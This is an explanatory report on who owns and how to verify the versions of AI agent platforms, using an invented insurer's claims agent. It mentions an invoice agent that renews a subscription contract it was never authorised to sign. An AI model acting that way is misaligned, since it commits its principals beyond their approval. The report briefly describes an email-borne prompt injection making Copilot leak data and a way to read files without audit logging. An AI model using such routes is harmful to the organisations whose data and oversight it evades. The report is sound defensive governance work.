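# Accountability for AI agent platforms and verification of their deployed versions

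## The parts of an AI agent platform and what its version means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task, carries it out through other software, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done or it reaches a limit. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and process invoices or insurance claims. An agent platform is the software and services that agents run on: the model, the software around it, the agent's tools and credentials, hundreds of packages from outside programmers, and the machines that host them. These parts come from different suppliers and change at different times.

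An organisation that runs agents must establish who is accountable for each part when something goes wrong with it, and how to verify which version of each part is running now, since written records may be out of date. Both problems are older than agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has advised organisations on patching since 2002, and the 2022 edition of its advice, *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, says that organisations still struggle with many topics from the early editions. Agents add parts that older inventories never had to cover, such as a file of English instructions or a model that another company hosts and can replace.

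### From the model to the platform

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or send a payment. It needs a harness to act as an agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, defines a harness as the software layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and an execution environment. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw are harnesses.

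Suppose a customer reports a cracked windscreen. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to look up the customer's policy. The harness checks that its rules allow the request, passes it to the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps.

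The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects comparisons from programming benchmarks. On one set of 50 mobile-app tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor, a difference of only about five tasks. In a better-controlled comparison from the same article, which changed only the harness, the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 tasks. Two companies that both "use Claude Opus 4.5" may therefore be running quite different systems.

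The system prompt contains the agent's standing instructions. It is ordinary text, often a single file, and anyone who can edit it can change how the agent behaves.

An agent gets its tools through tool servers, which often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering actions and data to agents. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a security study of MCP, such a server runs as its own operating-system process, performs every action on the database or payment system behind it, and stores the credentials for those systems. A tool looks to the agent like a named function, but what happens after the call depends on code outside the harness.

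Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that give the agent access to other systems. Two copies of identical software can do very different damage if one has a read-only database key and the other has a key that approves payments. The harness also adds limits, and Gertler and colleagues distinguish two kinds that vendors often group together as "security". A sandbox sets what the agent's code can reach, such as one folder and no internet. Permissions set what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking a person. An agent in a sound sandbox can still delete files without authorisation, so a record of the platform needs separate entries for the sandbox and the permissions.

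An agent platform is built on ordinary software. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers download from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). A container image combines the harness, its packages and the parts of an operating system they need, and a container is a running copy of that image. OpenAI distinguishes two hosting arrangements. In one, an enterprise runs the agent on infrastructure it controls, and only the model runs elsewhere. In the other, the provider operates the harness as well as the model.

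### Dependencies, vulnerabilities and patches

A dependency is third-party software that a system needs. If the harness uses package A, and A uses package B, then B is a transitive dependency of the harness, even though nobody on the harness team chose it. Transitive dependencies can make up most of an application. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) counted dependencies in 1,000 popular GitHub repositories for each of ten programming languages. JavaScript projects averaged 1,143 dependencies, more than 1,024 of them transitive. Rust projects averaged 558 and Swift projects 77.

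In March 2026, for example, someone uploaded two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a package that lets one program use models from many providers, to PyPI. The releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, stole passwords and keys from any machine that ran them. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts that the company found the attack after a bug in the malware crashed a machine on which an MCP plugin inside the code editor Cursor had pulled in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious releases were online for about 40 minutes. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image pins its dependencies to stated versions instead of accepting the newest.

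The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The programme assigns identifiers called CVE IDs so that different parties can be sure they mean the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-53846 is a flaw in OpenClaw that lets workspace settings make the harness run an arbitrary package-manager program. GitLab, a software-development company, lists all OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.2 as affected in its advisory database. Operators can use that entry only if they know which version of OpenClaw is running.

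A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a function. For the OpenClaw flaw, the patch is an upgrade to 2026.4.2 or later. Even after installation, some patches take effect only when someone restarts the software, reboots the machine or redeploys the application, so NIST tells organisations to confirm that a patch "is installed and has taken effect".

Container images have two kinds of name. A tag is a readable label, such as `claims-agent:prod`. A digest is a cryptographic fingerprint of the image's contents, so changing a single bit produces a different digest. According to the documentation of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, a tag can be moved to a different image, but a digest is fixed. If one engineer deploys `claims-agent:prod` on Monday and another deploys it on Friday, they may start different software. If both deploy by the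 same digest, they start the same image.

### Writing out a version

People usually give the version of a platform as the release number of its harness, but that number doesn't identify all the code even in the harness. OpenClaw's *Dependency locking* explains that the project keeps a lockfile (a list of the exact package versions that a build uses) with its source code, but that the main package users download has none, so the installer selects its dependencies during installation. Version 12 of the npm installer dropped support for the lock format that packages used to carry. Two companies that install the same OpenClaw release a week apart can get different sets of packages.

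The version number also leaves out everything beyond the harness. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists prompts, runtime images, tools, permissions and approval policies among the possible parts of an agent's release. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds the model's weights, the values it learns in training, and warns that a version number cannot fully describe their behaviour.

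An invented example shows what a fuller version looks like. An insurer runs an agent that reads claims, checks them against policies and pays the small ones. It uses an open-source harness that brings in about 600 transitive packages, two tool servers, a prompt file and a hosted model, which it calls by an alias, a name that the provider can point at a newer model. On 3 November the insurer tests the whole platform and writes down its version:

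| Part | Entry in the insurer's list | What can change while the harness number stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Release 4.2.1 | Nothing in this row |
| Packages | Lockfile with about 600 transitive packages, digest `b20f…` | A new installation without the lockfile selects newer packages |
| Container image | Tag `prod`, digest `7c1e…` | An engineer rebuilds the image or moves the tag |
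| System prompt | `claims-prompt.md`, revision 31 | A claims manager edits a sentence |
| Policy-lookup tool server | Release 1.8.0, the insurer's own code | Another team releases 1.9.0 |
| Damage-estimate tool server | An outside vendor's service; copy of its tool list from 3 November | The vendor adds or alters a tool |
| Model | Alias `large-latest`; the provider reported `large-2026-09-14` | The provider points the alias at a newer model |
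| Permissions and credentials | Policy file, revision 57: read all policies, pay up to €500 without approval | An administrator raises the limit or issues a broader key |
| Hosting | The insurer's own Kubernetes cluster, three containers | Kubernetes starts or stops containers |

The model row has two entries because the name a customer requests may not refer to one stable model. To address this, the agent-auditing system presented in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the requested name and the name the provider reports for each run.

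Even a complete list describes only the moment when someone compiled it. Gertler and colleagues therefore distinguish a release from a run, which is one session of work by the agent. They propose recording what ships, which parts may change afterwards, the configuration when a run begins, any material change during the run, and the state at the end. The configuration can change during a run because some coding agents can edit their own instructions and tool settings. When Gertler and colleagues filled in their template from Claude Code's public documentation, they found most of the release-level entries. Claude Code did not itself produce the records for the start and end of a run, or a dedicated log of changes in between, so an organisation that wants them has to assemble them.

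### Approved, reported, installed and running

On 17 November an advisory discloses a vulnerability in every release of the insurer's harness up to 4.2.1. Release 4.2.2 fixes it. At 13:00 the insurer's change board approves 4.2.2. At 14:10 an engineer builds a new container image. The build file specifies "4.2.2 or newer", and the harness project has already published 4.2.3, so the image contains 4.2.3. The engineer moves the `prod` tag to the new image and closes the ticket with the note "patched to 4.2.2". The three containers that have handled claims since the morning keep running the old code, because moving a tag does not restart them. The asset inventory that managers consult still holds the result of a scan from 1 November, before the last upgrade.

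By 15:00 the harness has four different versions, depending on what one means by the word:

| Kind of version | Meaning | The insurer's harness at 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved version | The version the organisation decided to run | 4.2.2 |
| Reported version | The version that a person, record, product or agent gives as the one in use | 4.2.0 in the inventory, 4.2.2 in the ticket |
| Installed version | The version present on disk or in the container image | 4.2.3 |
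| Running version | The code and model executing or answering requests now | 4.2.1 |

The vulnerable code is still paying claims, but a manager who reads the ticket will conclude that the agent is safe, and a scanner that examines only the new image will support that conclusion. The difference between the approved version and the running version is called drift, and it can grow without anyone making another decision. At 15:20 a hailstorm brings a rush of claims, and Kubernetes starts a fourth container, which loads the image that `prod` now points to. The agent then runs 4.2.1 and 4.2.3 side by side, and which version handles a given customer is a matter of chance.

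Other parts change in different ways. If the provider points `large-latest` at a new model that afternoon, the running model is no longer the approved one, even though nobody at the insurer has changed anything. A prompt change may not need a restart. In *Agyn* (2026), an open-source platform that keeps an agent's whole definition in reviewable configuration files, messages that arrive after an update start a new copy of the agent from the new definition. An edited prompt could therefore be in use within seconds, while a patched package in the same insurer's image takes effect only when someone restarts the containers. A restart would have taken the vulnerable release out of service in a few minutes, but the insurer had never assigned anyone to do it.

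## Who inside the organisation answers for an agent platform

Suppose a fraudster exploits the flaw in the insurer's old harness on the afternoon of 17 November, before anyone restarts the containers. The change board can correctly say that it approved the right release, and the engineer that the ticket asked for a new image. Yet no one at the insurer is responsible for explaining the loss or preventing the next one.

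Organisations separate responsibility from accountability, although people often use the two words interchangeably. Several people can be responsible for a task, which means they do the work. The accountable owner is the one named person who must answer for the result, even if others did all the work. That person needs enough authority to affect the result. If a head of platform cannot order a restart, making them accountable means they will be blamed for a missed restart, but it doesn't make the restart more likely to happen.

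### The responsibility matrix and the three lines

A responsibility matrix has tasks as its rows and people or teams as its columns. The common form is RACI, named after the four letters that fill the cells. R (responsible) marks those who do the work, A (accountable) marks the person who answers for it, C (consulted) marks those who give a view beforehand, and I (informed) marks those who hear about it afterwards. A row may have several Rs but must have exactly one A. Work cannot go ahead until everyone marked C has replied, so having many Cs slows the response to an emergency.

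Many companies combine the matrix with the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. In the first line, the people who deliver a service manage its risks from day to day. In the second, risk and compliance specialists set limits, monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two work and answers to the board, not to the managers it examines.

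At the insurer, the claims department and the platform team are the first line, and the risk department is the second. The security team belongs to both, because its engineers do first-line work when they revoke a key and second-line work when they set a deadline for patches and check who met it. If the same engineers install a patch and report that it has taken effect, nobody independent of the work has checked it.

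The insurer could fill in its matrix as follows. An A in a team's column stands for the named head of that team, with a named deputy for nights and holidays.

| Decision or event | Business owner (head of claims) | Platform team | Security | Risk | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness upgrade | C | A, R | C | I | – |
| Urgent package patch | I | A, R | R | I | – |
| Tool-server change | A | R | C | C | – |
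| Model change | A | R | C | C | – |
| Emergency stop | I | R | A, R | I | I |
| Retirement | A | R | R | I | I |

The head of platform answers for harness upgrades and package patches, because the platform team has the skills and the access. The team consults the head of claims before an ordinary upgrade, since a new harness can change how well the agent does its job. There may be no time for this with an urgent patch. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that a directive of 10 June 2026 from the US cyber security agency CISA cut the time allowed for patching the highest-risk flaws to three days. CISA's directives bind only US federal agencies, but an insurer that set itself the same limit would need to know in advance who decides. In both rows, the head of platform's A covers everything up to and including the restart. The work is finished when every container runs the patched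 release, and security has an R in the urgent row because it confirms this.

The head of claims answers for tool-server and model changes, even though they look just as technical, because they alter what the agent can commit the insurer to or how it judges a claim. OpenAI illustrates the difference with an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount are both within the agent's limits, so an engineer who checked only the payment limit would find nothing wrong, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody had authorised the agent to do.

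The head of security answers for an emergency stop, since someone must be able to halt payments at night without first finding the head of claims. The platform team stops the containers while security revokes the keys because, as OpenAI explains, stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Ending a task may leave an access token valid elsewhere, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. Restarting the agent is a separate decision, and OpenAI advises organisations to document the requirements for it beforehand. At the insurer, the head of claims would make that decision once security has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

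Retiring an agent is easy to forget, because nothing breaks if it is left in place. An agent that the claims department stopped using in spring may still hold a key that approves payments. The head of claims declares the agent finished, the platform team removes its containers and tool connections, and security deletes its credentials. Internal audit has no R or A in any row, because it would later have to examine its own decisions. It is informed of emergency stops and retirements so that it can review them, and an outside assessor may also review them later.

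### Two owners, or none

Filling in such a matrix is useful partly because it exposes disagreements that would otherwise surface during an incident. Suppose the heads of claims and security each believe they are accountable for an emergency stop. When the hailstorm begins at 15:20, security wants to halt the vulnerable agent, and claims wants to keep it running for customers with broken windscreens. Neither can overrule the other, and the agent keeps paying claims while they look for someone who can decide. With two owners, it can also go unnoticed that neither has acted, because each assumes the other has.

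Model changes easily end up with no owner. If the provider points `large-latest` at a new model, the platform team may expect the claims department to judge how the model handles claims, while the claims department considers models an IT matter. As a result, nobody reruns the tests of 3 November. A committee doesn't solve this. The consultancy RockCyber says the failure it sees most often is a governance committee with nine members and no single accountable person. The insurer's change board has the same weakness, since none of its members was assigned to check the containers after the vote.

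Agents also make it harder to work out afterwards who should have acted. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. CISA (2026), one of the partners, listed accountability gaps among the risks it addresses. The guidance describes an erroneous payment handled by several agents, with one planning, one retrieving records and one executing. Investigators struggle to tell which component or design choice caused the error because each agent had a narrow scope and the logs are fragmented.

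An organisation has good reason to name an owner for the outcome as well as for each component. The head of claims, for example, can answer for a wrong payment, refund the customer and order a stop on the day it happens. Engineers may need far longer to find out whether the prompt, the model or a tool server was at fault.

### What guidance, standards and law require

Under official guidance, someone must be responsible for an agent, but each organisation decides which post holds that responsibility. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies and clearly assign accountability for errors. They add that designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need human approval.

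NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 calls for clearly defined roles and an inventory of AI systems. It also gives executive leadership responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and calls for documented roles and lines of communication that are clear throughout the organisation. RockCyber concludes from these last two provisions that one executive should own the outcome and that everyone should be able to name that person. This is sensible advice, but "executive leadership" can also mean several people, so the framework alone does not rule out giving responsibility to a committee.

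In the mid-sized companies that RockCyber advises, responsibility for an agent platform usually goes at first to the head of security or risk, who already runs an inventory. This is practical, but the same person can end up both owning a risk and checking how well the company controls it.

NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST is also preparing control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of security controls, tailored from a general baseline. Two of the five planned overlays concern agents, one for single agents and one for several working together. When NIST last updated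 the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, it had issued only an annotated outline for predictive AI. Organisations that want a NIST control set for agents still have to assemble their own from the general catalogue.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, matters commercially because companies can be certified against it. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for the AI management system, and requires internal audits at planned intervals. Because it does not prescribe particular posts, the insurer's matrix or a very different one could serve as evidence for these clauses.

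OpenAI gives the most concrete advice on records, though it sells agents and so gains when customers feel ready to deploy them. Its checklist begins with an inventory of pilot and production agents that records each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take. Every tool, connector and skill also needs an owner. An update may add a write action to a read-only connector, and OpenAI advises blocking the new action until the appropriate owner has reviewed it. The checklist's inventory fields do not include versions, so the insurer would have to link its entry for the claims agent to the version list it wrote on 3 November. OpenAI also holds that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome, although contracts can give the vendor some of the duties.

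Part of this will become a legal duty in the European Union. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk AI system, called deployers, must follow the instructions of the provider that developed it and monitor the system. If the system may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so naming an overseer who could watch the agent but not intervene would fall short. The article does not require a single accountable owner.

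These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the regulation entered into force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems in the Act's Annex III, which include AI for employment, education and credit assessment. The annex's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it would include an agent that priced health insurance but probably not the insurer's agent.

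### Who owns AI security in practice

Surveys suggest that many organisations have not settled who is responsible for what, though several of the surveys come from companies that sell security products. HiddenLayer (2026), a maker of AI security software, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 73% reported internal conflict over the ownership of AI security controls. In its previous edition, 76% reported an ongoing internal debate about which teams should control AI security. The drop is weak evidence of a real change, because HiddenLayer describes the two results in different words and a sample of 250 is too small to detect a difference of three percentage points. "Conflict" could also mean anything from a quarrel over budgets to an agent that nobody looks after.

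ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports two surveys from 2025 that address accountability more directly. Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 office workers in the United States and the United Kingdom and found that a third did not know whom to contact when an AI problem arose. The Wharton business school's AI adoption report found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. The other two-thirds may not be much better prepared when an advisory arrives, because a chief AI officer can be accountable for a company's AI strategy without knowing that the claims agent exists.

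An organisation may clearly assign responsibility in writing but not enforce it. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security company Netskope distributes, 31% of organisations relied mainly on written policies and employees' compliance to enforce AI security, and another 11% had no means of enforcing it. Only 23% said they enforced it at the point of action.

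### How identity systems enforce ownership

An identity system can enforce one part of ownership, because it can refuse to create an agent for which nobody has given a name. Microsoft Entra is a directory in which companies keep staff accounts and access rights. Its Agent ID service gives each agent an identity of its own, and Microsoft divides the duties towards that identity among three roles:

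| Role | Usual holder | What the holder may do | Required when someone creates the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Business owner, product manager or team lead | Request access for the agent, decide whether to renew or remove it, disable it, delete it reversibly, change its sponsors | Yes |
| Owner | Developer or IT administrator | Change settings and credentials, add owners and sponsors, disable, re-enable, delete and restore the agent | No |
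| Manager | The agent's superior in the organisation chart | Request access for the agent's user account | No |

Microsoft's terms can mislead, because its "owner" is a technical administrator and its "sponsor" is closest to the accountable owner in a responsibility matrix. At the insurer, the head of claims would be the sponsor and a platform engineer would be the owner.

A sponsor can disable an agent but cannot re-enable it. In May 2026, Microsoft still listed both among the sponsor's powers. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a public log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows the newer rule in September that a sponsor who disables an agent by mistake must ask an owner or an administrator to recover it. This suits an emergency because a head of claims who notices strange payments can stop the agent at once and, if it was a false alarm, can get it restored with a phone call.

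*Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) explains that disabling an agent blocks users from reaching it and prevents it from receiving new tokens. Tokens issued earlier may still work, so the platform team still has to stop the agent's containers.

A compulsory sponsor field guarantees little more than that a name is recorded. If an employee creates an agent through an application and specifies no sponsor, that employee normally becomes the sponsor, so the person accountable for the business purpose may be a developer who was just experimenting. Microsoft also accepts groups as sponsors, gives every member of the group a sponsor's rights, and allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent. Several sponsors are useful as deputies, but the system does not enforce the rule of one A per row, so the insurer would have to.

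Group sponsorship can also cause delays. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* warns that when the directory works out a group's membership from staff records, a membership change can take up to 24 hours to reach the authorisation check. So someone who joins the claims team in the morning might be unable to stop its agent that afternoon.

None of the three roles includes patching or checking versions. Sponsors and owners look after the agent's identity and access, and the directory can record both correctly while the containers run version 4.2.1.

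When an agent's sponsor leaves the organisation, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager so that a human is always accountable, according to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*. But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* explains that the manager receives no notification unless an administrator has set up workflows to send one. The agent keeps all its permissions, and its new sponsor may not know it exists. Microsoft calls this "orphaned accountability".

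Microsoft offers workflow tasks that email the manager and any co-sponsors when a sponsor moves or leaves, and transfer the sponsorships. But managers can overlook an email. The insurer could ask the new sponsor to confirm within a week and disable the agent if they don't reply. Disabling it would at least reveal whether anyone still needed it.

### Unregistered and orphaned agents

An orphaned agent is one whose accountable owner has left or changed jobs without an effective successor. An unregistered agent never had an owner on record because the organisation does not know it exists. For example, a claims handler might, without malice, install a harness on a laptop and connect it to the office mailbox to sort photographs of dented cars. Nobody would know to send patches for it.

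In HiddenLayer's survey, 76% of organisations called shadow AI (AI used without the organisation's approval) a definite or probable problem, up from 61% a year earlier. HiddenLayer sells software that finds such systems, and the figure measures concern rather than the number of agents. Even so, a security leader who suspects that unapproved agents are in use cannot be sure that the organisation's inventory of agents is complete.

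The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to an authorised role. They advise organisations to compare the registry periodically with the agents that are live, and to deny access to any agent or key missing from it. To make this comparison, the insurer needs evidence from outside the registry: the agent identities in its directory, the containers in its cluster, the keys recently used to open the policy database, and the model provider's invoice.

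Suppose the registry lists 14 agents and the other sources show 16. One of the two extra agents is a copy of the claims agent that a developer started for a test in June and forgot, and it still has the June packages. The marketing department built the other. A check against staff records shows that the sponsor of a registered agent left in August. The insurer now has three agents to assign or shut down, and a review of the registry alone would have included only the third.

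Denying access to unknown agents works only if agents have their own identities. The agent on the laptop logs in as the claims handler, so the mailbox's logs show an employee reading email. OpenAI advises against treating agent and staff identities as interchangeable, but an employee who has bypassed the platform is unlikely to know this. To find such agents, the insurer has to check other sources, such as the programs installed on laptops and the network traffic to model providers. These checks should also cover developers' machines, because the LiteLLM malware was discovered through a code editor, which an inventory of production agents would not normally list.

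### One central owner or one in each business unit

A large organisation can give its agent platform to one central owner or let each business unit own the agents it uses. Suppose the insurer has eight units that all run agents on the same harness. With a central platform, one team reads the advisory of 17 November, rebuilds one image and restarts everything that uses it. With eight separate platforms, eight teams must notice the advisory, work out whether it affects them and find time for the upgrade, and the insurer stays exposed until the slowest team has finished. The difference is larger for a transitive package, because a unit may not know it has the package.

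A central team knows much less about the work. It cannot easily judge whether €500 is a sensible limit for payments without approval in a week of hailstorms, or whether a new model has become too generous with windscreen claims. It can also delay work. OpenAI cautions that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives, so a slow central team may lead some staff to use unregistered agents, which the team then has to find.

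The insurer's matrix already divides ownership by part, which avoids most of these problems. A central head of platform is responsible for the harness, packages, images and registry, and for issuing credentials. The head of each unit is responsible for the agent's purpose, prompt and spending limits, and for accepting a new model and retiring the agent. The argument for this split is that each decision goes to the person with the knowledge and access to make it. Patch times from companies that have tried the different arrangements would be stronger evidence.

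The two owners will disagree most often about restarts. The head of platform wants the patched code running, and the head of claims does not want an interruption during a storm. A workable rule is that the platform team restarts the agent before the deadline unless the head of the unit signs for the delay, giving a reason and an expiry date. The risk department keeps a list of these exceptions. The insurer might still run 4.2.1 through the hailstorm, but that would be the head of claims' recorded decision.

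A company with two agents and five engineers has fewer responsibilities to divide, so one person can be accountable for all of them, provided that somebody else checks whether the patched code is running.

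## How duties are divided with vendors and open-source projects

The insurer's responsibility matrix binds only its own staff, but outsiders write most of the code in its agent platform. When one of these outsiders discovers a flaw, the head of platform cannot act before hearing about it and may not be able to install the fix. The insurer's own duties depend mostly on who operates each part of the platform.

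### Four arrangements

In this table, "the organisation" is the one that uses the agent.

| Arrangement | Who learns of a flaw | Who builds the fix | Who installs it | Who can see the running version | Who tells customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-run platform | Usually the vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, if it chooses to or has to |
| Self-hosted commercial product | The vendor, or a customer who reports it | The vendor | The organisation | The organisation | The vendor, through advisories and direct notices |
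| Self-hosted open source | The maintainers | The maintainers, or anyone with the skill | The organisation | The organisation | The maintainers publish an advisory for whoever reads it |
| Agent embedded in another vendor's product | The supplier of the faulty part | The same supplier | The product's vendor, or the organisation if it hosts the product | The product's vendor, in part | The product's vendor, once it knows |

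A vendor-run platform leaves the organisation with the least work but also lets it inspect the least. If the insurer had used one on 17 November, the vendor would have been responsible for restarting the containers. The insurer would still have chosen the prompt, the €500 limit and the keys it handed over, and a vendor's patch can't fix a key that grants too much access. The insurer also could not have looked inside the containers to confirm the restart. A version number on the vendor's status page would still be a reported version, even if the vendor updated it promptly.

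With a self-hosted commercial product, the vendor writes the patch and the customer installs it. The vendor can truthfully announce that it has fixed a flaw while most of its customers still run the old release. It may not know which ones, because many self-hosted products send no data back.

Open-source projects owe their users less than vendors do. Code under common licences such as MIT comes "as is", and people can download it without leaving an address, so the maintainers cannot contact them directly. The insurer has to follow the project's advisories and compare them with its own list of versions. It can also fix the code itself, which customers of closed products usually cannot do, but it then runs a private variant that no advisory lists. Some companies sell support for open-source software, and their buyers are in roughly the same position as commercial customers.

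Agents embedded in another product are the hardest to track. Suppose the supplier of the insurer's document archive adds an assistant that summarises incoming letters, built on an open-source harness and another company's model. News of a flaw in the harness has to pass from the maintainers to the supplier and then to the insurer, which has a contract only with the supplier. If the assistant arrived in a routine update, the insurer may not have it in its inventory, in which case an advisory about the harness will look irrelevant.

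Most platforms mix these arrangements. The insurer's claims agent has a self-hosted open-source harness, a hosted model and a tool server run by an outside vendor. Its version list therefore needs another column for the source of security news about each part and the employee who receives it. Otherwise, an advisory could go to a purchasing manager who has left the company, and the platform team might not see it.

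### What contracts can require

A contract can require a vendor to share what it knows about flaws, though it can't make the vendor find them sooner. For an agent platform, the useful terms cover notice, versions, audits and component lists.

Changes and flaws need separate notice clauses. The insurer might ask for 30 days' warning before the model provider points `large-latest` at a new model, so that it has time to rerun the tests of 3 November. Urgent security fixes shouldn't wait 30 days, so the clause could let the vendor install them at once and explain them within a day. For flaws, the event that starts the notice period matters more than the number of hours allowed. A vendor that must give notice within 24 hours of "confirming" a vulnerability can investigate for weeks before it says anything. Changing "confirming" to "becoming aware of" would bring earlier warnings but more false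 alarms.

A version clause can require the vendor to state the harness release, the exact model and the list of tools in use, preferably in a form that the insurer's software can read. It should also require a dated history of these details, because a customer may dispute a November decision in March, when the system may have changed.

Audit rights let the customer, or an assessor it appoints, inspect the vendor's records and controls. Large vendors usually prefer to give every customer the same auditor's report, since thousands of separate inspections would be unworkable. The insurer could accept this, provided the report covers the agent service it buys, and keep a right to ask for more after an incident.

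A component list lets the customer check for itself whether a vendor's product contains a package such as LiteLLM. Vendors sometimes object that the list would help attackers and competitors. A confidentiality clause partly addresses this objection. Instead of providing the list, the vendor could promise to tell the customer within two days whether a named CVE affects its service.

Some of this is already compulsory for insurers in the European Union. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. The provider must also report developments that could materially affect the service. The article does not mention model versions or component lists,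 so the insurer has to negotiate for those.

A small customer may get only the vendor's standard terms, but it can still protect itself through technical choices, such as calling a dated model name instead of an alias if the provider offers dated names.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, imposes security duties on those who make software and connected devices for the EU market. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties in Article 14 took effect on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. Legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but not these reporting duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies use the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting platform to file incident reports under several other EU laws.

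Under Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The same deadlines apply to a severe incident that affects the product's security, except that the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and are not public. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and this notice matters more to the insurer than the reports do. These duties do not apply to a flaw that nobody has exploited.

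From December 2027, manufacturers must also supply free security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years, and publish information about flaws they have fixed. They must check the third-party components they use. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must report it to the maintainers and share any fix they have written.

They must also compile an SBOM, a machine-readable list of components, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies. In the JavaScript projects that Bhuiyan and colleagues examined, such a list would leave out about nine in ten dependencies. Authorities can demand the list, but customers have no general right to see it, so the contract clause remains useful.

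The Act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards. These are organisations, typically foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use without selling it as manufacturers. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities cannot fine it. Volunteers who only contribute code have none of these duties. If volunteers maintain the insurer's harness, the Act may therefore not require anyone to tell the insurer about a flaw. A company that builds the same harness into a commercial product has a manufacturer's duties for the whole product.

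The Act covers only some hosted services. It applies to remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed. The Act would probably cover the vendor's servers for a coding agent that people install on their laptops, but it generally does not cover an agent that people use only through a website.

### Why hosted agents can have flaws without CVEs

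CVE identifiers help many separate operators find and patch the same flaw. When a vendor runs the only copy of a service, it can quickly fix the flaw for everyone, and customers have no version number to compare with an advisory. The vendor may therefore see little reason to publish anything about the flaw, especially if doing so would embarrass it.

The CVE Program's rules allow identifiers for flaws in hosted services, and recommend them when a flaw could cause significant harm or someone other than the supplier must act or assess a risk. Microsoft has gone further since June 2024 by issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. In June 2025, for example, it published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw that let an incoming email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, although it had already fixed the service.

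A flaw rated below critical can still go unannounced. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman described a way to make Copilot read a file without recording it in the customer's audit log as usual. According to Korman, Microsoft rated the flaw "important", fixed it and declined to issue a CVE. Customers didn't need to install a patch, but they had reason to assess their older logs, which might be incomplete. An insurer investigating a leak from that summer could wrongly conclude from the customer's log that Copilot had never opened the leaked file.

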